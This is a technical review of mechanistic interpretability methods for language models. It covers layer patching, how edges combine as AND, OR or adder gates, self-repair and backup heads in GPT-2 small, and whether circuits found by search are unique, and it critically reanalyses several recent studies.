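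They first copied the state of the name at one layer into all later layers, so that it stopped changing after that layer. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" was on average 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. To find which earlier layers were necessary, they passed Merkel's state through only a few of them and gave the others the state of a different name, such as Bill Gates. A greedy search skipped as many layers as possible at each step while keeping the answer right.

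The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. A third of the paths in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only the state at the end of the path and replaced everything before it, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, later tokens must also read the name at earlier stages of the path, so a single attention edge at one layer couldn't carry all the information needed for the answer.

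When the search could use deeper layers, it found a different path that also worked for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer, with 9.5 steps in Llama and 10.5 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path could be joined to the end of the other.

Hochman and colleagues say that the model may never use the alternative paths unless an experiment forces it to. Where these paths end also depends on the method. In Llama, they ended at layer 13.9 on average when the skipped layers received a different name, and at layer 17.7 when those layers received an earlier state of the same name. The results are good evidence that the model can recall a fact in several ways, but weaker evidence that it normally spreads the work over all of them.

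### One layer against all later layers

A large gap between patching one layer and patching many can look like direct evidence of a distributed computation. Shih and colleagues report such a gap for two word tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten examples followed by a word to convert. The corrupted version put the examples' answers in the wrong order, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

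The researchers copied the last token's state from the correct prompt into the corrupted one. In one condition, they did this only after layer 7 in Qwen or layer 8 in Llama. In the other, they repeated it after every later layer. On 64 prompts per model, the repeated patch always produced the right answer. The single patch achieved 1.4% of the repeated patch's gain in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama, where the interval included zero.

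The success of the repeated patch is weak evidence that the information about the task is spread over many layers. The patch includes the last block, and the model computes the next token's logits only from the last token's state after that block. Replacing this state makes the model predict the same next token as on the correct prompt. The patch could therefore fail only on answers longer than one token, and it was almost certain to succeed wherever the computation takes place. Patching the last block alone would have worked nearly as well, so the experiment compares an early layer with the final one more than it compares one layer with many. When Li and colleagues patched the end of a sequence, they left out the last token because its state similarly contains the accumulated result.

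The failure of the early patch is also unsurprising. To build a steering vector for each task, Shih and colleagues searched for the attention heads that most improved the answer. The heads they selected were in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, all after the patched block. The patch came before these heads wrote to the last token, and they still read the corrupted examples afterwards. A patch after block 8 would fail in the same way if a single head in layer 13 performed the whole computation.

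Patching each layer separately would be more informative. The score would jump from near 0 to near 1 at a single layer if that layer brought in all the information about the task, and would rise gradually if many layers contributed. The two published scores, near 0 for an early block and 1 for a patch that includes the last block, are consistent with either pattern.

Shih and colleagues wanted to know whether a steering vector works by recreating the state that the model normally has at that layer. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and the natural change itself did almost nothing, which is good evidence that the vectors work in some other way. They do not use the gap to argue for a distributed computation, and they acknowledge that the failed patch leaves open whether the task is represented at another position, in a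 later layer, or across several activations.

### When a patch finds nothing

The same caution applies whenever patching one layer at a time has no clear effect. The information may not have reached the tested position yet, as in the word tasks, or it may already have moved elsewhere, as in the late layers of the associative models. Other components may also compensate for the change, or the patch may not work.

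*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) uses 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one right and one wrong single-token continuation. Marín ran each model with the wrong token at the end, replaced the state at one layer with the state from the run with the right token, and measured how much of the right token's logit this restored. A score of 1 means full recovery.

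In LLaMA-2 13B, the average was close to 0 at all depths. In Mistral 7B, it reached 0.32 on questions that required a rule from the field, but with a standard deviation of 0.96. Marín concludes that no single layer stands out, but says this could reflect either a distributed mechanism or a localised one that the patch failed to detect.

However, the design Marín describes should not have produced this result. The two runs differ only in their last token, and states at earlier positions don't depend on later tokens, so those states are identical in both runs. Patching the last token's state therefore removes the wrong token's effect, and the rest of the run must exactly match the run with the right token. The score should be 1 at every layer, including the first, where the patch is equivalent to swapping the tokens. If the patch had mistakenly targeted an earlier position, it would have replaced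 a state with an identical one, and every score would be exactly 0. Averages near 0 with a standard deviation near 1 fit neither case.

Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, because it recovered fully at every layer, which Marín considers impossible for a valid patch at the first layer. But in this design, a valid patch should give full recovery. The StableLM-2 scores can't be right either, since they averaged 1.38 on one group of questions. The most likely explanation for all three models is an error in matching the saved states to the patched layers, so the scores provide little evidence about whether the mechanism is distributed.

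A positive control would have caught this. Before interpreting a null result, a researcher can run a patch whose result is known in advance. Here, replacing the last token's state just before the output must score 1, so any other score means the code needs fixing.

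## Backups and interactions that single-edge cuts miss

A model may keep working after a researcher cuts an edge that carries everything an update needs, because another edge can supply the same information. The simplest example is the OR gate that Conmy and colleagues built, where cutting either input alone doesn't change the output.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the edges into a component by how the component combines them. Suppose two senders each send 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and an ADDER gate outputs the sum:

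| Gate | Clean run (1, 1) | One sender noised (0, 1) | Change | Corrupted run (0, 0) | One sender denoised (1, 0) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Noising starts with both senders at 1. Setting one to 0 turns off an AND gate but not an OR gate, because the OR gate's other input is still 1. Denoising starts with both senders at 0. Setting one to 1 turns on an OR gate but not an AND gate, because the AND gate's other input is still 0. So noising misses OR gates, denoising misses AND gates, and both find ADDER gates.

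A greedy search finds only half of a gate that testing each edge alone would miss. It keeps one input of an OR gate when noising, as ACDC does, and one input of an AND gate when denoising. In the AND case, restoring the first sender changes nothing, so the search discards that edge but leaves the sender at its clean value. Restoring the second sender then completes the gate, so the search keeps only the second edge.

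Noising and denoising each miss some heads in GPT-2 small on the sentence with two names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that some heads that can take over from the name movers have little effect under noising, like inputs to an OR gate. Duplicate-token heads have almost no effect under denoising, because they matter only when other heads are active too.

The AND and OR labels also depend on which prompt counts as clean. If the senders send 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, an AND gate stays at 0 when the researcher corrupts only one sender, so noising now misses it. For a hidden bit, the choice of clean prompt is arbitrary, so reporting which swap had no effect is safer than calling the edges AND or OR.

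Chen and colleagues run an existing search method once with noising and again with denoising. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. They tested this on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, using three tasks and comparing circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, whose gradient scores miss OR gates entirely. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising, and they varied less between random seeds. For Edge Pruning with 1,000 edges on the sentence with two names, two circuits disagreed on about 90 fewer edges on average.

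They also checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. In the circuits from ACDC, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

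However, the proportions of the three gates depended heavily on the search method. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of each, and Edge Pruning gave far more ADDER edges. Both methods searched the same model, so many of the labels must come from the search method. The sorting also assumes that the noising and denoising circuits should have equal numbers of edges. If the noising circuit is too large, ordinary ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND. A label from this procedure is a good reason to test two particular edges by cutting them together, but it doesn't replace that test.

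The gates also explain why two common tests of a circuit can select different edges. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour includes every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. The reverse is true of the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour, which includes every OR input but only one input of each AND gate. A circuit can therefore do well on either test and still omit some of a gate's inputs.

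### Measuring an interaction

Cutting two edges together shows how they combine. Let $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ be the damage from cutting each edge alone and $\Delta_{ij}$ the damage from cutting both. Their interaction is

$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

For the gates in the table, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND, 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for OR, and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for ADDER. A positive interaction means that each edge partly made up for the loss of the other. A negative one can mean that the model needs both edges at once, but two edges in series also produce a negative interaction, because cutting either one stops the signal.

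Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint damage from cutting more than two edges is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. Four edges have eleven such terms: six for pairs, four for triples and one for the whole set. These terms can be large enough that a bigger cut does less damage than a smaller one. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

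In D8, cutting the four-edge route removed 0.532 of CUS, and the four separate cuts removed 0.472 in total, so the interaction terms add up to 0.060. Joint damage greater than the sum suggests that the edges partly back each other up. Shih and colleagues call the route "partly synergistic", which could suggest that the model needs all four edges at once. If it did, cutting any one of them would do most of the damage, and the joint damage would be far less than the sum.

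The small total hides larger interactions with opposite signs. Subtracting each edge's effect alone from its effect with the other three already cut gives its combined interaction with them:

| Edge | CUS removed alone | CUS removed after the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 | +0.134 |
| Layer 23, hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 | +0.189 |
| Layer 25, hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 | −0.039 |
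| Layer 19, move | 0.113 | 0.021 | −0.092 |

The edges in layers 22 and 23 most likely back each other up. The move edge matters less once the hidden-bit edges are cut. This makes sense because the next bit depends on both the current bit and the move, so the move is less useful without the current bit.

Some group of three or four edges probably interacts, in addition to any pairs. If only pairs interacted, each pair's interaction would count in two rows, and the last column would add up to twice 0.060, or 0.120. It adds up to 0.192, although sampling noise may explain part of the gap.

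Positive interactions may also arise because CUS counts which answer the model prefers, and an answer changes only when its lead disappears. Suppose the edited bit leads by 1.5 logits and two edges contribute 1 logit each. Cutting one leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays the same, and cutting both changes it. The edges look like an OR gate when measured by CUS, even though their effects on the logits add up. Shih and colleagues report the effects of these cuts only as CUS, so some of the apparent backup in D8 may come from this threshold. Distinguishing actual backup from the threshold effect would require calculating the interactions from logits.

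A researcher can also look for a backup without knowing where it is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a component's interaction with the rest of the model as its noising effect minus its denoising effect. A negative value indicates a backup. The interaction is 0 − 1 = −1 for one input of an OR gate and 1 − 0 = 1 for one input of an AND gate.

### Self-repair in the sentence with two names

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. The three name mover heads contributed 2.52 logits directly to this difference, but removing all three lowered it by only 0.28. This partial compensation is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, when they observed it between the layers of Chinchilla 7B.

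Wang and colleagues had already identified eight "backup name mover" heads that take over when the name movers are gone. These are the direct contributions to the right name's lead that Gong and colleagues measured:

| Heads | Intact model | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

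The known backups account for only about half of the self-repair. The rest comes from heads whose combined effect was against the right name before the name movers were removed and slightly in favour of it afterwards. These heads include the two negative name movers, which oppose the right name less when the name movers are missing.

The interaction formula also works for groups of heads. Removing the name movers costs 0.28 logits, removing the eight backups costs 0.30, and removing all eleven heads costs 1.30. The interaction between the groups is

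$$1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$$

Removing either group alone therefore misses more than half of the joint damage. Testing the heads one at a time is no better, because the eleven single effects add up to only 0.67.

### Looking for backups after a cut

If the main route is known, a researcher can remove it first and then test everything else. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation. They remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without the main heads, and measure how much its effect grows. For a candidate $u$ and a set of main heads $S$, the score is

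$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

where $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the heads in $M$. The size of a change $v$ in the logits is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2\Big], \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $i$. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by those probabilities, so a shift that raises all logits equally counts as zero.

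In the OR gate, removing the second input changes the output only when the first is gone, so the second input scores high. A head scores zero if removing it has the same effect in both conditions, whether it is irrelevant or equally important in both. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. When they do, no score based only on those three quantities can tell them apart.

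The change in a head's effect on the logits also equals the sum of its interactions of every order with the removed set, so the researcher gets this total without testing every combination. For 141 candidate heads, the procedure takes 283 evaluations of the model on the set of prompts.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the score ranks the eight known backups above the other heads. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing gives 0.5:

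| How the heads are scored | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removal from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removal after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in that gradient score after the name movers are gone | 0.938 |
| Growth in the removal effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Gradients did almost as well as actual removals, so comparing the two conditions matters much more than how one measures the effect. The result also depends on removing the name movers first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage and depth, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

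A test of whether the selected heads do the repairing removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond. The lead fell by another 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads. But it fell by 1.36 for eight heads chosen by the best gradient method, none of them known backups. A large drop shows that the model relies on the selected heads once the name movers are removed, but it doesn't identify them as backups.

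The method is less precise than its AUC suggests, since only four of its top eight heads are known backups. Ranking heads by how strongly their activity varies with that of the name movers reached an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything, but removing the heads this ranking selected matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely. Across twelve further tests with four kinds of head, the method's score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with measured repair. GPT-2 small is the only model in the study with a list of known backups. In eight other models, removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random ones, but in only five did it do more damage than a simple baseline of removing the next induction heads.

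Conditional co-ablation also needs a main set to start from, and Gong and colleagues tested it on heads, not edges. But the same comparison is easy to make with edges, and scoring them one at a time already provides half the measurements needed.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units already oppose the main signal in the intact model, rather than switching on after a failure as the word "backup" suggests. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition stops, and the behaviour partly recovers.

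They tested this by changing the signal gradually. For a pair of prompts with different answers, let $a$ be a main unit's activation on the prompt under study and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. They set the unit to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the unit its value from the other prompt.

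An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but not one the researcher chose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the activation to zero applies a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond a full swap. On the false statement the dose is +2, which doubles the signal the ablation was meant to delete. Replacing the activation with an average works better overall, but it can still give extreme doses when the two prompts differ only slightly, including one with a size of 5.1.

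Ahmad and colleagues then measured what a later unit $r$ contributes to the lead of the right answer at each dose. They replaced its activation with the value from the partner prompt, in a model dosed in the same way, and recorded how much the lead fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, they report that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A unit with a positive slope $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight. Suppose a counterweight has a baseline of −0.2 and a slope of −0.8, so that it contributes −1.0 in the intact model and −0.2 when the signal is removed. A researcher who only removed the signal would see its contribution rise by 0.8 and might call the unit a backup, although its contribution to the right answer is negative in both cases.

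The main evidence comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, which supports a smooth response but doesn't rule out a gentle curve.

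They also tested GPT-2 small on the sentence with two names, changing two of the name movers and measuring ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The clearest case of compensation was a negative name mover, a head that already worked against the right answer. Its slope was −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127.

In the larger models, the study covers only one task and one token position, and only units selected because they write words related to truth or falsehood. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and is no longer linear.

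### What would separate the two accounts

The accounts conflict less than their terms suggest. A unit with a negative slope contributes more as the main signal weakens, but its contribution in the intact model need not be negative. If the baseline is 0.5 and the slope is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. Gong and colleagues would describe this unit as a dormant backup, and Ahmad and colleagues as a counterweight. The eight known backups together make a positive direct contribution in the intact model, so "opposition" describes them poorly.

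The disagreement is about when the response begins. Consider a component that outputs the smaller of 1 and $a + b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the effect of removing $b$ grows as soon as $a$ falls, which fits a fixed slope. With $a$ at 0.75, for example, removing $b$ lowers the output by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75. If both are 2, removing $b$ has no effect until $a$ falls below 1, so the response acts like a switch.

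Results from Gong and colleagues support the first. They weakened the name movers in four equal steps and measured the damage from removing a backup at each stage. The damage rose almost evenly, from 0.047 logits to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But these are averages, and if a backup switches on at a different point for each prompt, the average can rise steadily even though no single response does. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted have the same weakness.

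Head 6 in layer 10 may be an exception to the dose account. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of only −0.012 for this head, within two standard errors of zero. They acknowledge that a unit would contradict their general conjecture if it had no coupling in the intact model and activated only after an ablation.

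But the two experiments are too different to settle the question. One experiment set three name movers to zero and measured the head's direct contribution. The other moved two name movers towards their values for the opposite name and measured the head's total effect. A dose of 0 also keeps whatever the two prompts have in common, so a head that responds when the name movers are set to zero might not respond to a dose of 0. When Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference convention, all ten heads followed the law.

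A better test would weaken the same three name movers in small steps, both towards zero and towards the opposite name, and record the head's response separately for each prompt. A response that starts with the first step would support the dose account, while one that stays flat up to a threshold would support a switch. The answer affects whether the head belongs in an explanation of the intact model, because a counterweight already influences the normal output and a switch that stays off does not.

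### Cutting singly, jointly, then conditionally

Whichever account is right, the same sequence of cuts will catch many cases that a single-edge test misses. A researcher starts by cutting each candidate edge alone, which takes 32 cuts for the attention edges in D8. Where matched prompts exist, the researcher can also restore each edge alone in the corrupted run to check for OR gates.

The next step is to cut all the candidate edges together and compare the damage, preferably measured in logits, with the sum of the single-edge effects. If the two are close, the single-edge effects are probably a fair description, although positive and negative interactions can cancel out, as they partly do in D8. If the joint damage is much larger, some edges are backing each other up.

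Then the researcher leaves the strongest edge cut and tests each of the others again. In D8 this would take 31 more cuts and might have moved the layer-23 edge close to the top, although it had the weakest single effect of the four. Adding the edge with the largest new effect and repeating would build a four-edge route in 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 122 cuts, compared with 35,960 for testing every set of four. As a control, the researcher can first cut an unrelated edge that does similar damage, then retest the others. If they gain just as much importance, the gain is probably due to damage in general.

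Cutting a second edge after the first can still miss an effect that has several backups. If any one of three edges is enough to produce the behaviour, cutting two of them changes nothing. Cutting all the candidate edges together would reveal the effect, and the researcher could then restore them one at a time, with the others still cut. Each of the three edges would bring the behaviour back by itself. The final set of edges still needs to be tested on new prompts.

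## Whether the route found is the only one

Even if a set of edges passes every test on new prompts, many other sets might pass too. If another search of the same model finds different edges that work equally well, a researcher can say that the apple's location can travel through the first set, but not that it has to. In very small networks, a researcher can check how often several circuits work equally well by trying every possible circuit.

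### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When they ran every possible subnetwork by itself, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons of each of these circuits as logic gates.

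They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of each. They tested these assignments of values to neurons with interchange interventions, and 159 got a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

The count of 85 makes the problem look worse than it is, because a working circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. The two algorithms are more worrying because they compute different intermediate values, yet both passed a test that many researchers treat as strong evidence. So a perfect score for one algorithm doesn't rule out another that nobody has tried.

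The median network had 38 explanations (combinations of a circuit and an interpretation) with two neurons per hidden layer, and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

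### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for the same problem in GPT-2 small. Its authors used DiscoGP, the method that learns which edges to keep, and added a penalty for choosing edges that an earlier circuit already contained. The circuits have to work with every other edge set to zero. On the sentence with two names, the search found these two:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
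|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges found in at least one of them. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, two good circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

Two random sets the size of A and B would share about 46 edges. A and B share twice as many, even though the search penalised every shared edge. The paper still describes an overlap this low as close to chance. Without the penalty, which is the usual way to run the search, two runs that differed only in their random starting values overlapped by 18.5%. Someone who saw that much agreement might not suspect that a circuit with much less overlap existed.

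The team then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The paper takes this as evidence against a common core. However, each new circuit can only shrink the set of edges common to all and enlarge the combined set, so the ratio between them was bound to fall. Eleven shared edges is also more than chance would produce, since 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all.

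When the researchers kept only 11 edges shared by their circuits, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Among those 11, they found a three-edge circuit with which the model was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

To test whether any of these three edges is indispensable, the team cut them in the otherwise intact model:

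| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Testing single edges would miss all three. But the pattern is strange for edges in a chain. Cutting the last edge already stops everything the chain sends directly to the output, so a second cut can do further damage only through other connections of the same components. It is unclear why that would take the model from almost perfect to well below guessing, or why all three pairs would do equal damage. Logit differences for the same cuts would show how close the first cut brought the model to a wrong answer.

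When the team forbade all three edges, the search could no longer find a circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded again after they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately. The paper concludes that the core is necessary only for the combined task. But in one half the right name always comes first, and in the other it always comes second. A circuit can succeed on either half by copying the name in a fixed place, without detecting which name occurs twice, so these circuits may be solving an easier task.

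### Does the intact model use them?

A search that sets thousands of edges to zero and then optimises what remains could assemble a subnetwork that can do the task alone but doesn't do it in the intact model. The results for A and B give this objection some support. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others. If B did the task independently in the intact model, the model should still succeed after this removal, but it was right only 46% of the time.

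Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or B works only when much of the rest of the model is inactive. Either possibility conflicts with the paper's claim that such circuits work independently and are already active in normal operation. DiscoGP also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it may have added edges to A for that reason alone. Removing only the edges that A doesn't share with B would show which explanation is right.

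A more specific doubt concerns the three-edge circuit, which includes head 7 in layer 10, one of the two negative name movers. In this circuit, the head's queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt, so it gives every position the same weight. If it lowers the score of each name it reads, it would lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. Nobody has confirmed that the circuit works this way, but it would explain how a head that normally lowers the right answer's score can produce that answer when almost everything else is zero.

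The paper's experiments with other methods partly answer the objection, because they show that very different circuits can arise even when removed edges are not set to zero. Edge Pruning learns a mask as DiscoGP does, but fills the removed edges with values from corrupted prompts. When the researchers trained the mask only to make the model prefer the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%.

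When they trained it to reproduce the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. The requirement matters because many circuits can choose between two names, but fewer can match everything the model predicts.

ACDC gave a similar result when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer. When it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, its circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. The circuits varied more when it used zeros, averaging 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every run.

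These controls show that the choice of circuit is not unique, but not that the intact model runs several mechanisms in parallel. To test for that, a researcher would have to take an otherwise intact model, corrupt the edges found only in A, then those found only in B, then both groups together, and check whether the joint damage is much larger than the sum of the separate damages.

### The argument from counting

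*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 logits to the right answer. There are 20 ways to choose three of them but only ten possible totals, from 6 to 15, so some choices must have the same effect. The proof applies this idea to a whole model. It treats the effect of a circuit as the sum of the effects of its edges, and two circuits with the same effect must exist if

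$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

Here $E$ is the number of edges in the model, $s$ the number in a circuit, $B$ the largest effect of any edge on any output, and $\delta$ the difference we are willing to ignore. $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of outputs measured on each. The left side is the number of circuits, and the right side is an upper limit on how many effects we can tell apart. For two circuits that also share few edges, the left side must be even larger.

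This result doesn't directly carry over to GPT-2, for two reasons. First, the proof assumes that both circuits behave like the full model, but two circuits can have the same effect as each other without doing so. Second, the condition fails in GPT-2 small for any test with 156 prompts or more. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, which gives 156 edges and fewer than $2^{156}$ possible circuits, while the right side of the condition is at least $2^D$.

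Prompts from the same task have related effects, so the number of distinct effects is probably far below the limit, and many circuits could still coincide. But the theorem doesn't establish this for GPT-2, where the evidence comes from the experiments.

### Different edges, same behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the model uses different mechanisms when two searches return different edges. They changed the words in a task while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. They drew the words from four bands according to how often the words occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands.

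Running ACDC three times per condition in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the edges could have concluded that the model processes rare words differently.

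The circuits' behaviour did not support that conclusion. When the researchers added the edges found in only one condition to the edges common to all five, accuracy on words from other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on words from the band where ACDC had found the edges. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band were also interchangeable. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, but a circuit from one run did as well on another run's test data as on its own.

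Keeping only the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Keeping those that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

The OR gate suggests why the two rules give such different results. Each run of ACDC keeps only one of the two edges into the gate. If each edge is missing from at least one of the five circuits, the strict rule discards both. But one of them must appear in at least three circuits, so the majority rule keeps it. With three interchangeable edges, the majority rule can also fail, because the five runs might split two, two and one. When it succeeds, it keeps one edge of a redundant pair and doesn't show that the other exists.

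Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the state at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. This adds little, because they report the result for the layer where the swap worked best, which was usually close to the output. A state there almost determines the next token, however the model computed it.

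A better check is whether the method can recognise two mechanisms when they exist. In small transformers trained for this check, the first token of the prompt determines whether the rule is to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

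The interchangeable circuits in Pythia therefore probably perform the same computation. But the method gives each edge one score for all token positions, so it could miss a difference in the positions at which the circuits use an edge.

The researchers distinguish three reasons why circuits can vary: the search is unstable, several subgraphs are sufficient, or the model has several independent pathways. They find direct support for the first two and consider the third possible, but write that establishing it would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

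### Edges that come along with their source

Many studies test a circuit of edges by keeping whole components. Suppose a search selects 2 of the 50 edges that leave a head. An edge-level test keeps those 2 and corrupts the other 48. A source-level test keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was higher in the source-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. That test therefore made a core that had lost most of its ability look almost complete. These figures apply to the common core, not to complete circuits, but they show how much unselected edges can contribute.

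A source-level test could seriously mislead someone studying a single edge. If a head sends the apple's location to five later heads and the claim is about one of those edges, the test keeps the other four as well. It would support the claim even if that one edge carried nothing.

### A circuit with no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a second circuit and didn't find one. They studied unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should continue with a thing or an event. Their score was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

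Using the gradient method EAP-IG, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85% in each of four models. The circuit contained 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the others. They then corrupted only the 20 highest-ranked edges in the full model, compared this with other sets of 20, and ran the search again without those edges:

| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 edges | Without the most damaging other 20 | Best new circuit without the top 20 |
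|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.016 |

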